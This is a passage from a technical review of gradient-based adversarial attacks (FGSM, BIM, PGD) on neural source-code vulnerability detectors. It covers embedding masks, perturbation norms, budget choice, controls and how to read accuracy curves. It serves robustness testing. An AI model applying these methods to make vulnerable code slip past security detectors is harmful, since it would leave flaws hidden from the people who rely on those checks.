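    L = loss(f(E), y)          # a single number
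    G = gradient of L with respect to E     # n × d
    E = E + α · M · sign(G)    # n × d
    E = clip(E, E0 − ε, E0 + ε)
prediction = f(E)
```

This is FGSM when K = 1 and α = ε, and BIM when there are more, smaller steps. The attack changes only E, the copy of the embeddings for this one function, and leaves the weights and the embedding matrix V fixed. For a CodeBERT detector, E holds 393,216 numbers.

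The last line has to start from the changed embeddings. If the program passed the token numbers to the detector again, the lookup would fetch the original embeddings and the perturbation would be lost. Running the attack with ε = 0 catches many mistakes of this kind, because the result should match the detector's ordinary output exactly.

### Which rows may change

The array usually contains padding rows that do not represent any code. In the network of Russell and colleagues, `greet` has 23 tokens and 477 rows of padding, so padding makes up about 95% of the array. A convolutional network without a mask processes padding the same way as code, which gives the attacker thousands of extra numbers to change. In the earlier linear estimate, these extra numbers raise the largest possible shift in the score from 0.3 to 6.5.

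A transformer normally has an attention mask that hides padding from the other tokens, so the padding has no influence on the verdict and its gradient is zero. Programs often work out the mask from the token IDs. When an attack supplies embeddings instead, the experimenter may have to supply the mask too, or the model will treat the padding as code. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection via adversarial training-based data augmentation*, pad or cut functions from BigVul to 512 tokens. The average function in their training data has 312 tokens, so a function of that length gets 200 rows of padding. In functions longer than 512 tokens, the attack cannot perturb the code that was cut, because it never reaches the detector.

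The markers at the start and end of the input also need masking because programmers cannot edit them. Perturbing the start marker is especially effective when the detector uses that position to classify the code.

A stricter mask allows changes only to identifiers, the names in a program. Chen and colleagues find them with Tree-sitter, a program that parses source code, and Li, Wu and Zhao restrict δ to the names of functions, variables and classes. In `greet`, an attacker could rename the function (updating the calls to it), the parameter and the buffer. These account for five of the 23 tokens, or 65 of the 299 numbers. A parser also labels `strcpy` as an identifier, but renaming it would make the program call a different function or none, so the mask must exclude library calls. Chen and colleagues filter the syntax tree to keep only names that do not affect what the program does.

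Li, Wu and Zhao justify the restriction by arguing that slightly perturbing a keyword could change what the code does. Replacing `while` with `if` in the text does change the program, but slightly shifting the vector for `while` doesn't turn it into another keyword. A better reason for the mask is that it limits the attack to the parts of a program that someone could safely rename. Chen and colleagues similarly describe discarding perturbations that alter data or control flow. Such a check can be used to select eligible names, but not to test a vector, because a vector has no data flow.

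Masks can also protect a program's behaviour by confining the attack to added material. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, describes an attack on malware detectors that adds a payload to the malicious file and applies FGSM repeatedly to the payload's embedding alone, so the rest of the file stays intact and still works. An equivalent attack on source code would add a statement that does nothing and perturb only its tokens.

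### Settings that distort the result

Transformers add a position vector to each token's embedding. Zhu and colleagues perturb only the token embeddings and leave the position vectors unchanged. If the model simply adds the two, applying δ to either one gives the same sum. Perturbing both, each with its own budget of ε, doubles the possible change. It is also a mistake to feed the summed array back in as token embeddings, because the model then adds the positions twice. The test with ε = 0 reveals this error. Models such as CodeBERT also rescale the sum before the first transformer block, so the same ε is a different amount of change before and after that step.

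Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, should be off during an attack. Otherwise each step of BIM uses the gradient of a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues describe this problem for training, where they recommend switching off the same parts for all the steps on an input. Dropout can also inflate the measured success rate of an attack. If dropout alone makes the detector err on 5% of runs for a certain input, a version of BIM that checks the prediction ten times and stops at the first error would "succeed" about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰) even if its perturbation had no effect.

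This mistake is easy to make with recurrent detectors. PyTorch can compute gradients through its fast GPU version of an LSTM only when the network is in training mode. That mode also turns dropout on, so the experimenter has to set the dropout rate to zero separately.

Very confident predictions cause a different error. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a score of 17 or more gives a probability that rounds to exactly 1. The computed gradient of the loss can then be zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged and the detector looks robust. If the detector has one output score, the attacker can avoid this by using the gradient of the score instead and reversing its signs when the code is vulnerable. The result has the same signs as the gradient of the loss.

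The choice of label in the loss also matters. Kurakin and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on FGSM examples could become more accurate on perturbed images than on clean ones. FGSM had used the true label to build each perturbation, and the classifiers had apparently learned to recognise the resulting pattern. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking and recommend using the model's predicted label when testing with one-step methods. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, whose perturbations are presumably less predictable.

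The true and predicted labels give the same perturbation for inputs that the detector classifies correctly, but different perturbations for inputs it gets wrong. Suppose a detector with two labels is right on 90 of 100 functions, and an attack flips half of the predictions it tries to change. With the true label, the attack turns 45 correct predictions into errors and pushes the ten existing errors further from the true label, so accuracy is 45%. With the predicted label, it also flips five of the ten errors into correct predictions, so accuracy is 50%. Attacking only the correctly classified functions removes the difference. If BIM uses the predicted label, it has to take that label from the unaltered input and keep it fixed, because otherwise the attack would reverse direction as soon as it succeeded.

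### One variable, many perturbations

Even a correctly implemented attack treats a program as rows of numbers with no rule connecting them. In `greet`, the name `buf` appears once in its declaration and once in the call to `strcpy`. A detector that keeps names might represent both with the same embedding. But the surroundings differ, so the gradients differ too. Suppose embeddings have three numbers and ε = 0.01:

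| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of `buf` | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Gradient at the declaration | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gradient in the call | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| After FGSM, declaration | 0.21 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| After FGSM, call | 0.19 | −0.11 | 0.06 |

One variable now has two vectors. A variable that appears ten times in a CodeBERT detector receives ten perturbations of 768 numbers each, and they are almost certain to differ somewhere. Renaming the variable would replace the same old embedding with the same new one in all ten places, so it would add an identical row each time. No renaming can produce ten different rows. (CodeBERT's tokeniser complicates this slightly, because it can treat a name after a space and the same name after a bracket as different tokens. The rule then holds separately for each of the two forms.)

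Li, Wu and Zhao avoid the problem in their training method, SPACE, by using one perturbation per identifier and copying it to every occurrence. A name that the tokeniser splits into several pieces gets one row per piece. The gradient for a shared perturbation is the sum of the gradients at all occurrences, which for `buf` is (0.2, −0.6, 0.3). Both copies of the embedding therefore move to (0.21, −0.11, 0.06).

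Sharing one perturbation across occurrences weakens the attack. Separate perturbations are predicted to raise the loss by 0.013, which is ε times the sum of the six absolute gradients. A shared one is predicted to raise it by only 0.011, because the two gradients for the first entry partly cancel. If the gradients at different occurrences cancelled completely, a shared perturbation would have no first-order effect, while separate ones could still raise the loss. Sharing keeps the program's names consistent, but the new vector still need not belong to any token.

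*Coca* (2024) trains graph-based detectors on rewritten programs and argues that code changes that preserve behaviour correspond approximately to perturbations in embedding space. This is reasonable for a renaming, which replaces some vectors with others. It fits an inserted statement less well, because the insertion adds vectors and shifts the position of every later token. Neither case implies that an arbitrary perturbation corresponds to a code change.

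An attacker who perturbs embeddings can make changes that one who edits text cannot, so Zhu and colleagues call the first attacker strictly stronger. This holds only if the budget ε is large enough to include the changes possible in text. If ε is small, the nearest usable replacement name may lie outside the permitted range, and each attacker can then make changes that the other cannot. A detector could therefore withstand every small perturbation of its embeddings and still fail when someone renames a variable.

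An embedding-space attack therefore tests how sensitive the network is to small changes in its internal vectors, not how it responds to a rewritten program. Miyato and colleagues drew the same distinction when they introduced the method for text. They did not propose their training as a defence against an adversary, because a perturbed embedding maps to no word and an adversary would presumably have no access to the embedding layer. An attacker who could change the embeddings inside a running detector could also change its verdict directly. In the network of Russell and colleagues, for example, renaming `buf` has no effect, but FGSM can still shift the vector of the placeholder for names differently at each of the five places where it appears in `greet`.

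## How is the strength of the perturbation chosen?

For images, ε has an obvious scale because pixel values run from 0 to 255 in every picture and for every model. The budget of 8 in *Decoupled Networks* (2018) therefore means eight steps of brightness, or about 3% of the range. People can also look at the altered image to judge whether ε is too large. Dhaliwal and Shintre chose a smaller ε for colour photographs than for handwritten digits because larger changes made the photographs unrecognisable.

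Embeddings have no fixed range, and nobody can tell by looking at a perturbed vector whether it still represents the same token. The scale of embeddings also varies between models. PyTorch initializes an embedding layer with a standard deviation of 1, whereas BERT, the transformer design behind CodeBERT, uses 0.02. Before any training, ε = 0.01 is therefore 1% of a typical entry in PyTorch's layer and 50% in BERT's.

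Training does not fix the scale of the embedding vectors either. Multiplying every token and position vector by 10 would leave the detector's predictions practically unchanged, because CodeBERT rescales their sum, but it would reduce the effect of FGSM with the same ε to about a tenth.

### Three norms

A value of ε also means little without its norm. Let δ be an array of changes with n rows, one per token, and d numbers in each row. Three norms are common:

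- the maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute entry in the array
- the Euclidean norm per token, ‖δᵢ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in row i
- the Frobenius norm, ‖δ‖F, is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries in the array

FGSM changes every number by exactly ε unless its gradient is zero. The change to one token then has length ε√d, and the whole perturbation has length ε√(nd). For a CodeBERT detector with 512 tokens of 768 numbers each, the two factors are about 27.7 and 627. The same budget of 0.01 therefore allows very different perturbations:

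| Norm that ε = 0.01 limits | Largest change to one number | Largest change to one token (length) | Largest change to the input (length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.01 | 0.277 | 6.27 |
| Euclidean, per token | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.226 |
| Frobenius | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Every value in the first column is the same because the other two norms let an attacker use the whole budget on a single number. Spread evenly, a Frobenius budget of 0.01 changes each number by only 0.000016. A Frobenius budget also favours attacks on short functions, because if it is spread evenly over the tokens, each token in a 23-token function can move 4.7 times as far as each token in a 512-token function.

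The same ε can therefore describe different attacks in two papers. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) perturbs embeddings with ε = 0.01, but it divides the gradient g by its Euclidean norm instead of taking signs. If that norm covers the whole array, as the paper's formula suggests, FGSM with the same ε makes a perturbation with 627 times the Euclidean length on an input of 512 × 768 numbers. The predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₂ for the paper's method and ε‖g‖₁ for FGSM. The rise for FGSM is between 1 and 627 times as large, depending on how evenly the gradient is spread across the input.

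Attacks with the same name can use different norms. For example, the FGSM software described in *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning* (2024) lets the user choose among the maximum norm, the Euclidean norm and the sum of absolute changes.

### Tying ε to the embeddings

One remedy is to express ε as a fraction of the typical embedding's length. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, did this when training chat models to refuse harmful requests. They set the limit for each token at 5% to 10% of the model's average embedding length, depending on the model. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, used the same range for GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters:

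ε = r × (average of ‖Eₜ‖₂ over the ordinary tokens in the batch), with r = 0.05, 0.075 or 0.10,

where Eₜ is the embedding of token t. The average depends on which texts share a batch, so the absolute limit varies slightly during training. Someone testing a detector can avoid this by computing one average over all the test functions.

For FGSM, ε is the per-token budget divided by √d, where d is the embedding dimension. If a detector with d = 768 had embeddings with an average length of 2, a 10% budget would be 0.2 per token, or 0.0072 in the maximum norm. An ε of 0.01 would then allow a change of about 14% of the average length.

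The budget ε can also be chosen from the distance to the nearest other token, which shows whether the perturbation could reach the embedding of a real replacement. For example, if `buf` has the embedding (0.20, −0.10, 0.05) and the closest usable name, `tmp`, has (0.26, −0.04, 0.02), they are 0.06 apart in the maximum norm and 0.09 apart in the Euclidean norm. From ε = 0.06 upwards, FGSM's permitted range includes `tmp`. Below 0.03, every permitted vector is closer to `buf` than to `tmp` in the maximum norm. Only names that could replace `buf` should count, since the nearest vector of all might belong to an operator or to the same name with a space in front.

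In a large model, a budget of 5% to 10% of an embedding's length is probably much too small to reach the embeddings of most other tokens. For example, two embeddings of length 2 at right angles are 2.83 apart, so a budget of 0.2 covers 7% of the distance. Some pairs of tokens are much closer together, so the distances have to be measured for each model.

Sweeping ε avoids assumptions about the embeddings. The experimenter measures accuracy at ε = 0, then increases ε until accuracy levels off. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* recommends plotting accuracy against ε for image classifiers to find the value at which performance collapses. For embeddings, the useful range could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, so it makes sense to multiply ε by a roughly constant factor at each step after zero (0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 and so on).

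Choosing a single ε by its results is risky. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025), which attacks a detector of false data in vehicle networks, advises tuning ε to limit distortion while keeping the attack success rate high. This suits an attacker, but a success rate measured at an ε chosen to make it high is a poor basis for comparing detectors. Reporting the success rate across a range of ε values avoids this problem, as does fixing ε on separate data before the test.

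### One budget, unequal tokens

Embedding length varies widely between tokens, which an average doesn't show. In *STRATA*, Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly (2021) trained code2seq, a model that predicts a method's name from its body, on three Java datasets and one Python dataset, and compared each token's frequency with the length of its embedding. Rare tokens had short embeddings and more frequent tokens had longer ones, but the most frequent tokens had short ones again. Springer and colleagues suggest that a rare token appears too seldom for the model to learn much from it, and that a token that appears almost everywhere does little to distinguish one method from another.

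The following lengths are invented, but they follow this pattern. With ε = 0.01 and 768 numbers per token, FGSM changes each embedding by a length of 0.277:

| Token | Length of embedding | Change as a share of length |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, such as a project's own function name | 0.5 | 55% |
| Frequent, such as a common variable name | 4.0 | 7% |
| Extremely frequent, such as a semicolon | 1.0 | 28% |

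The same ε more than halves some vectors and barely changes others, depending on how often their tokens appeared in training. This matters most in models that, like CodeBERT, rescale each vector before the first block, because a given change then has more effect on a shorter vector. Springer and colleagues expect their finding to hold for other models of code, but they tested only code2seq, so anyone attacking a detector should measure its embeddings first.

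Xhonneux et al. and Elimadi apply the same limit to every token in an input, which does not remove this inequality. Making the limit proportional to the length of each token's vector would equalise the relative change, but it would allow almost no change to rare names. Neither choice is clearly right, but a study can at least report results for rare and frequent tokens separately.

### Step size and number of steps

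BIM's step size α and number of steps K have to suit the budget ε. *SDN-Based False Data Detection* sets α = ε/K, which moves a number by the full ε only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. If the sign differs at one step out of ten, the number ends 0.8ε from its original value.

An attack with a random start must be able to move each number farther in total. A number that starts at −ε has to travel 2ε to reach the opposite limit, but K steps of α = ε/K take it only to zero. Elimadi takes ten steps of 2.5ε/10, which total 2.5ε, enough to cross the permitted region with 0.5ε left over. *Decoupled Networks* uses 20 steps of 2 with ε = 8, for a total of 5ε.

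In a sweep over ε, α has to grow with ε. Otherwise, raising ε beyond αK has no effect, and the detector seems to withstand the larger budgets.

The effect of α also depends on how the attack computes its step. If it uses the sign of the gradient, an α of 0.0005 changes each number by 0.0005 and moves a token of 768 numbers by 0.014 in Euclidean distance. If it instead divides the gradient by its Euclidean norm, the same α moves the token by only 0.0005.

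### Published settings for code models

The two code-specific training methods from the previous section use perturbations of very different strengths. Li, Wu and Zhao limit the Frobenius norm of each identifier's perturbation. For vulnerability detection they start at zero and take three steps of length 0.0005, so the perturbation can't be longer than 0.0015, whatever the value of ε. Chen and colleagues use ε = 0.02 in their main settings. In the experiments that isolate the effect of their training method, they use ε = 0.03 with three steps.

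Their formula clips the perturbation at ε without specifying a norm. If the limit of 0.02 applies to each number, a token's vector of 768 numbers can move by up to 0.55, about 370 times as far as a one-piece identifier can under the settings of Li, Wu and Zhao. If the limit applies to the vector's Euclidean norm, the token can move only 13 times as far.

The table also lists the text models for comparison. GraphCodeBERT is a version of CodeBERT that uses the data flow between variables, and CodeT5 is a transformer that can also generate code.

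| Source | Model and task | Embeddings perturbed | Norm | Budget | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Wu and Zhao | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT: vulnerability detection | identifiers | Frobenius, per identifier | at most 0.0015 | 3 of 0.0005 |
| Li, Wu and Zhao | same models: code search, questions about code | identifiers | Frobenius, per identifier | at most 0.00015 to 0.0015 | 3 of 0.00005 to 0.0005 |
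| Chen and colleagues | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5: vulnerability class and line | identifiers | unspecified | 0.02 or 0.03 | 3 (with 0.03) |
| *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework* | phishing emails | all tokens | Euclidean | 0.01 | 1 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | chat models | tokens of the prompt | Euclidean, per token | 5% to 10% of average length | 10 |
| Elimadi | GPT-2 Small: next-token prediction | all but the special token | Euclidean, per token | 5% to 10% of average length | 10 |

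All these settings come from training, where the perturbation size is chosen to produce a better model. Chen and colleagues compared 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 and chose 0.02, which gave the best results on unaltered code. This comparison does not show how large a perturbation a finished detector can withstand. The best value also varies with the task. For code search with CodeBERT, Li, Wu and Zhao chose steps of 0.0005 for Ruby and 0.00005 for the other five languages.

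### Controls

The most informative control is random noise of the same size. For FGSM, this means randomly adding or subtracting ε for each number the attack may change. Noise drawn uniformly from −ε to ε is too weak a comparison, because its Euclidean length is about 58% of FGSM's. If random signs reduce accuracy almost as much as FGSM does, ε is large enough to damage the input in any direction, and the result provides little evidence that following the gradient matters.

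Detectors can tolerate a lot of random noise. In *A Study on Mixup-Inspired Augmentation Methods for Software Vulnerability Detection*, Daneshvar, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained LineVul on extra vulnerable examples with randomly altered vectors. In one version, they set about 10% of the numbers to zero and enlarged the rest to compensate, which typically changes a vector by a third of its length. This detector reached an F1 score of 38.1%, compared with 38.5% for one trained on unaltered copies of the vulnerable examples. The noise did little harm, although it was several times larger than the budgets of 5% to 10%.

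The same control is useful in training. Li, Wu and Zhao also trained GraphCodeBERT with random perturbations, which alone produced 45% to 67% of the full method's protection against three renaming attacks, so not all of that protection can be attributed to the gradient.

The sweep can start at ε = 0, where the attack should reproduce clean accuracy exactly. At each larger budget, the experimenter can double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. Elimadi used a related test, accepting a model as robust only if its loss under ten steps was within 0.10 of its loss under one step. Four of the six adversarially trained models passed. For the ordinary model, ten steps raised the loss by 1.64 and one step raised it by less than half that, leaving a gap of 0.91.

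A one-step test can be badly misleading. Another of Elimadi's models, trained using only one-step attacks, had a loss of 1.20 under a one-step attack but 24.70 under a ten-step attack. The typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell from 30% to about two in a hundred billion.

Restarts are useful only with random starting points, because BIM always gives the same result from the same starting point. An input counts as broken if any run succeeds, so a fair comparison with random noise must give the noise the same number of attempts. If a single random perturbation flips 1% of predictions and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts flip about 18%.

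### Reading the curve

Every correctly classified input has a critical budget, the smallest ε at which some permitted perturbation makes the detector misclassify it. For the linear detector with the four-number input, this is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, 0.48/2.6, or about 0.185. Under a perfect attack, accuracy at a given ε is the share of all inputs that are correctly classified before the attack and have a critical budget larger than ε.

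As the budget grows, the curve typically falls slowly, then steeply where many critical budgets lie close together, and finally levels off. Under a perfect attack it cannot rise, because a perturbation that fits within a budget of 0.01 also fits within 0.02. If the measured curve rises, the attack at the larger budget has missed perturbations that it found at a smaller one. FGSM may have stepped too far, or BIM's steps may have become too large. Counting an input as broken if any smaller budget broke it removes the rise and gives a better estimate.

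If accuracy stays close to its clean value as ε increases, ε may still be tiny compared with the embeddings. Other possible causes are step sizes that do not grow with ε, zero gradients, or a mask that leaves too few tokens to change. To tell these apart, the experimenter can raise ε to the size of a typical embedding entry and add it with random signs to the embedding of every code token. If the detector's output scores barely change, the perturbation is probably not reaching the network.

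Accuracy alone may not show that a perturbation has made a detector useless. Very large perturbations may make a detector give the same answer for every function. If that answer is "not vulnerable", accuracy is about 94% on LineVul's version of BigVul, where fewer than 6% of functions are vulnerable, but only a little over 50% on Devign, where nearly half are. Plotting recall and the false-positive rate separately reveals the failure, because both drop to zero.

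The accuracy curves of two detectors can also cross as ε increases. Suppose one detector has an accuracy of 80% at ε = 0.001 and 10% at ε = 0.01, while the other has 65% and 30%. The first looks more robust at the smaller ε and the second at the larger, so a study that tests only one ε could rank either detector first.

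## How far does accuracy fall under FGSM and BIM, overall and by vulnerability class?

A limited search of the literature found no published accuracy figures for FGSM, BIM or PGD on an undefended source-code vulnerability detector, either overall or by vulnerability class. Such figures may exist, but researchers have mostly aimed white-box attacks at other code models. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a systematic review, lists attacks on models that identify a program's author, predict names or types, summarise code, generate it, or match similar binaries. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) reports that Yefet and colleagues used FGSM on code models and that Srikant and colleagues used PGD. Both groups used gradients to choose edits to a program's text, and neither attacked a vulnerability detector. Chen and colleagues perturb the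 embeddings of a model that predicts the vulnerability class, but they do this to train the model.

Researchers give several reasons for avoiding gradient-based methods. Mercuri and colleagues consider them "usually not effective" for source code. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) calls white-box attacks less practical because models usually run on remote servers, and *Shield broken* (2026) makes the same objection to attacks that need a model's confidence scores. The 2022 paper also says that DAMP, the renaming attack by Yefet and colleagues, needs one-hot inputs and so does not apply to CodeBERT, which splits names into pieces.

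These are good reasons for an outside attacker to choose another method. They matter less to a detector's developers, who have the weights and can perturb a CodeBERT model's embeddings directly. Results from image classifiers cannot substitute for measurements on detectors, because a perturbation limit in units of brightness has no equivalent in an embedding layer. How far accuracy falls for a typical detector therefore remains unknown.

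### FGSM and BIM at equal ε

When an attacker has access to the detector's own gradients, BIM should usually lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM does. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses FGSM as its main gradient-based test, although it describes PGD as substantially stronger.

The difference in accuracy under FGSM and BIM depends on ε. When ε is very small, the signs of the gradient hardly change between BIM's steps, so both attacks end at almost the same point. When ε is large enough for either attack to fool the detector on nearly every input, accuracy is again similar. Any advantage for BIM should therefore be clearest at intermediate values, and a study that tests only one value of ε could easily miss it. Comparing the ε each attack needs to halve the detector's accuracy avoids this problem.

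A comparison of FGSM and BIM is fair only if both attacks use the same norm, mask, label and functions, and BIM takes enough steps. FGSM sometimes succeeds where BIM fails, so an experimenter who wants the strongest result can run both and count a function as successfully attacked if either one changes a correct prediction.

Running both attacks on the same functions also makes small differences easier to interpret. Suppose FGSM breaks 200 of 500 functions and BIM breaks 220. If BIM breaks the same 200 and 20 more, the difference is very unlikely to be chance, because equally strong attacks would produce a split this one-sided only about twice in a million experiments. But if BIM alone breaks 80 functions and FGSM alone breaks 60, equally strong attacks would differ by at least this much about 11% of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, so a study should also report how many functions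 each attack breaks that the other doesn't.

### FGSM transfers better than PGD in a malware study

*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) studied a different task, malware detection, and found FGSM stronger than PGD when the attacker lacked the target's gradients. The target was a random forest that classifies Windows programs as malicious or harmless. The researchers used a transfer attack: they trained a small neural network to imitate the forest's outputs, computed perturbations on this surrogate and applied them to the forest. An attacker could try the same approach on the random-forest version of Russell and colleagues' detector, which also has no useful gradient.

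The inputs were 30 measurements of each program file, such as its size and the number of libraries it imports, rather than source code. Alevcan and colleagues rescaled each measurement to a standard deviation of 1, so an ε of 0.15 lets each one change by up to 0.15 standard deviations. PGD took ten steps of ε/4. Its formula has no random start, which makes it the same as BIM.

The test set contained 1,195 files, about half of them malicious:

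| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 88.2% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 81.1% | 84.0% | 2.9 |
| 0.05 | 67.9% | 72.2% | 4.3 |
| 0.10 | 54.6% | 63.8% | 9.2 |
| 0.15 | 47.1% | 56.3% | 9.2 |
| 0.20 | 47.3% | 54.8% | 7.5 |

The study reports most of these results as attack success rates, which count every misclassified file as a success, including those the forest misclassified before the attack. At ε = 0.01, for example, the reported success rate for FGSM is 18.9%. The forest misclassified 11.8% of the unaltered files, so the attack raised the error rate by only 7.1 percentage points.

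Alevcan and colleagues conclude that PGD overfits the surrogate, meaning that it exploits quirks of the surrogate that the forest does not share. This is plausible, but their figures do not support it well. Their transferability score is the success rate on the forest divided by the success rate on the surrogate. Working backwards from the published scores gives a surrogate success rate of about 66% for both attacks at every ε. If this is correct, PGD was no better than FGSM even against the surrogate, so there is no sign of overfitting. The nearly constant rate also conflicts with the paper's statement that success on the surrogate rises with ε.

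PGD's perturbations were about 21% shorter than FGSM's on average, which explains part of the accuracy gap. At ε = 0.10, PGD's perturbation was about as long as FGSM's would be at ε = 0.078. Interpolating between the published results puts FGSM's accuracy at ε = 0.078 at about 60%, compared with 63.8% for PGD at ε = 0.10, so the gap shrinks from 9 points to about 4. The same adjustment makes almost no difference at ε = 0.20.

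The difference at ε = 0.15 is too large to be sampling error in 1,195 files. However, the study's significance tests treat the eight budgets as separate observations, although every result comes from the same files, forest and surrogate. A low p-value is therefore weak evidence that FGSM would also transfer better between two source-code detectors. The study also does not contradict the usual advantage of iterative attacks when the attacker has the target's own gradients.

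### How accuracy can hide the damage

The malware data were balanced, so accuracy and recall fell by similar amounts. At ε = 0.15, for example, FGSM lowered recall from 89.3% to 47.5%. Vulnerability data are often far from balanced, and the same attack can then change the two measures by very different amounts.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable. A detector catches 40 of them and correctly clears 940 of the 950 safe functions. An attacker then perturbs the 40 detected vulnerable functions and makes the detector miss 36 of them, a success rate of 90%. The last column of the table shows the result if the attacker instead perturbs every correctly classified function, including the safe ones, with the same success rate.

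| | No attack | Attack on flagged flaws | Attack on all correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught, of 50 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Safe functions cleared, of 950 | 940 | 940 | 94 |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 94.4% | 9.8% |
| Recall | 80% | 8% | 8% |
| Precision | 80% | 29% | 0.5% |

After the attack, the detector misses 46 of the 50 flaws, but its accuracy is still 94.4%. A program that called every function safe would score 95.0%. With the same attack success rate, the same detector could have a reported accuracy of 9.8% if a different set of functions were attacked. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the study reports which functions it attacked.

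If an attack targets only vulnerable functions, then

fall in accuracy = share of functions that are vulnerable × fall in recall.

In the example, recall falls by 72 percentage points, but accuracy falls by only 3.6 points because 5% of the functions are vulnerable. The same loss of recall would lower accuracy by about 34 points on Devign, 5 on Draper VDISC and 3 on BigVul.

A study can show such differences by reporting the attack success rate alongside the fall in overall performance, as *HogVul* (2026) does for code-level attacks.

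### Why accuracy can fall below 50%

FGSM and BIM can push a detector's accuracy below the 50% that random guessing between two labels gives on average, because they use the correct label to move each input towards the wrong one. If ε is large enough to move every input to the wrong side of the threshold, accuracy falls to 0%. A detector with a clean accuracy of 90% falls to 36% under an attack with a 60% success rate.

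Reversing the detector's predictions would not be a useful defence. For a detector with 90% accuracy on clean code and 20% under attack, reversal would raise accuracy on perturbed inputs to 80% but lower it on unaltered code to 10%. An attacker who knew about the reversal could submit the code unchanged.

An accuracy near 50% is harder to interpret than one near zero, because a detector that gives every function the same answer also scores about 50% on balanced data such as Devign. To score 10% on such data, a detector must misclassify both vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions.

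### Comparing vulnerability classes

For a yes-or-no detector, the accuracy for a class such as CWE-476 is recall on functions with that flaw, because safe functions have no CWE type. If the detector names the type, flaws that it finds but labels incorrectly also count as errors. An attack may change a prediction from stack-based overflow (CWE-121) to heap-based overflow (CWE-122) more easily than to "not vulnerable", so a class with a close relative could lose more accuracy even if the detector still flags every flaw. Reporting missed and mislabeled flaws separately makes this visible.

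Some datasets also combine several vulnerability types into one class. According to *Code2Image* (2021), the mixed category in Draper VDISC includes improper input validation (CWE-20), use of an uninitialised variable (CWE-457) and buffer access with an incorrect length (CWE-805). The accuracy loss for this category is an average over quite different flaws and could mostly reflect the most common type.

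Even for a single type, a large loss of accuracy has several possible causes.

**Low clean accuracy.** A class may have low accuracy under attack just because the detector was poor at recognising it to begin with. In this invented example, the same attack affects two classes:

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy under attack | 45% | 25% |
| Fall in percentage points | 45 | 25 |
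| Attack success rate | 50% | 50% |

Class B has lower accuracy under attack, class A loses more percentage points, and the attack success rate is the same for both. The success rate is the most useful of the three for comparing sensitivity because it excludes functions that the detector already misclassified. Clean accuracy should appear next to it, but cannot replace testing the detector under attack. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* cites earlier research that found clean accuracy a poor predictor of accuracy under perturbation.

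**Closeness to the threshold.** A detector may classify most functions in a class correctly but only just. A function with a 0.55 probability of being vulnerable needs a much smaller push than one with 0.95, if the two are equally sensitive to perturbation. Sensitivity varies too, though. Near the original input, the critical budget is roughly

ε* ≈ m / ‖g‖₁,

where m is the distance between the detector's score and the threshold, and g is the gradient of the score. With m = 1, a function whose absolute gradients add up to 50 has a critical budget of about 0.02. If they add up to 200, it is 0.005.

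An experimenter can separate the two effects by comparing functions from different classes that have similar clean scores. If the difference in success rates disappears, distance from the threshold probably explains it, but if it remains, one class may have larger gradients. Long functions can contribute to this because they give the attacker more numbers to change. Comparing functions of similar length tests whether length explains the difference.

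In Draper VDISC, buffer overflows are about 19 times as common as CWE-469. If CWE-469 proved easier to attack, the cause could be the shortage of training examples or something about the flaw itself. Retraining the detector with only about one in 19 of the overflow examples would help separate these explanations. If overflows then became as easy to attack as CWE-469, the shortage would be the likely cause. The experiment needs several training runs, because detectors trained on the same data from different random starting weights can differ in robustness.

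A shortage of examples can also cause the weaknesses described above, because a detector may be less accurate and less confident on flaws it has rarely seen. Comparing only functions with similar scores would then remove part of the effect of scarcity. The comparison would show how the effect arises, but it would not show that scarcity is unimportant.

Mercuri and colleagues point out that models that read code as tokens can learn the names of functions and variables instead of the flaw. If most examples of a class come from one project, a model may be able to recognise the class from that project's naming habits alone. To test this, an experimenter can run the attack once on identifiers only and once on all other code tokens. If a class is unusually sensitive to the first attack but not to the second, its detection probably depends on names more than that of other classes does. The classes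 compared should have similar numbers of identifiers, since more tokens give the attacker more to change. This explanation does not apply to the original detector by Russell and colleagues, which replaces all ordinary names with the same placeholder.

*Semantics-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) warns that safe code mislabelled as vulnerable could falsely appear to withstand an attack. A vulnerability class with more of these errors than others could therefore look more robust than it is.

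### How many test cases a comparison needs

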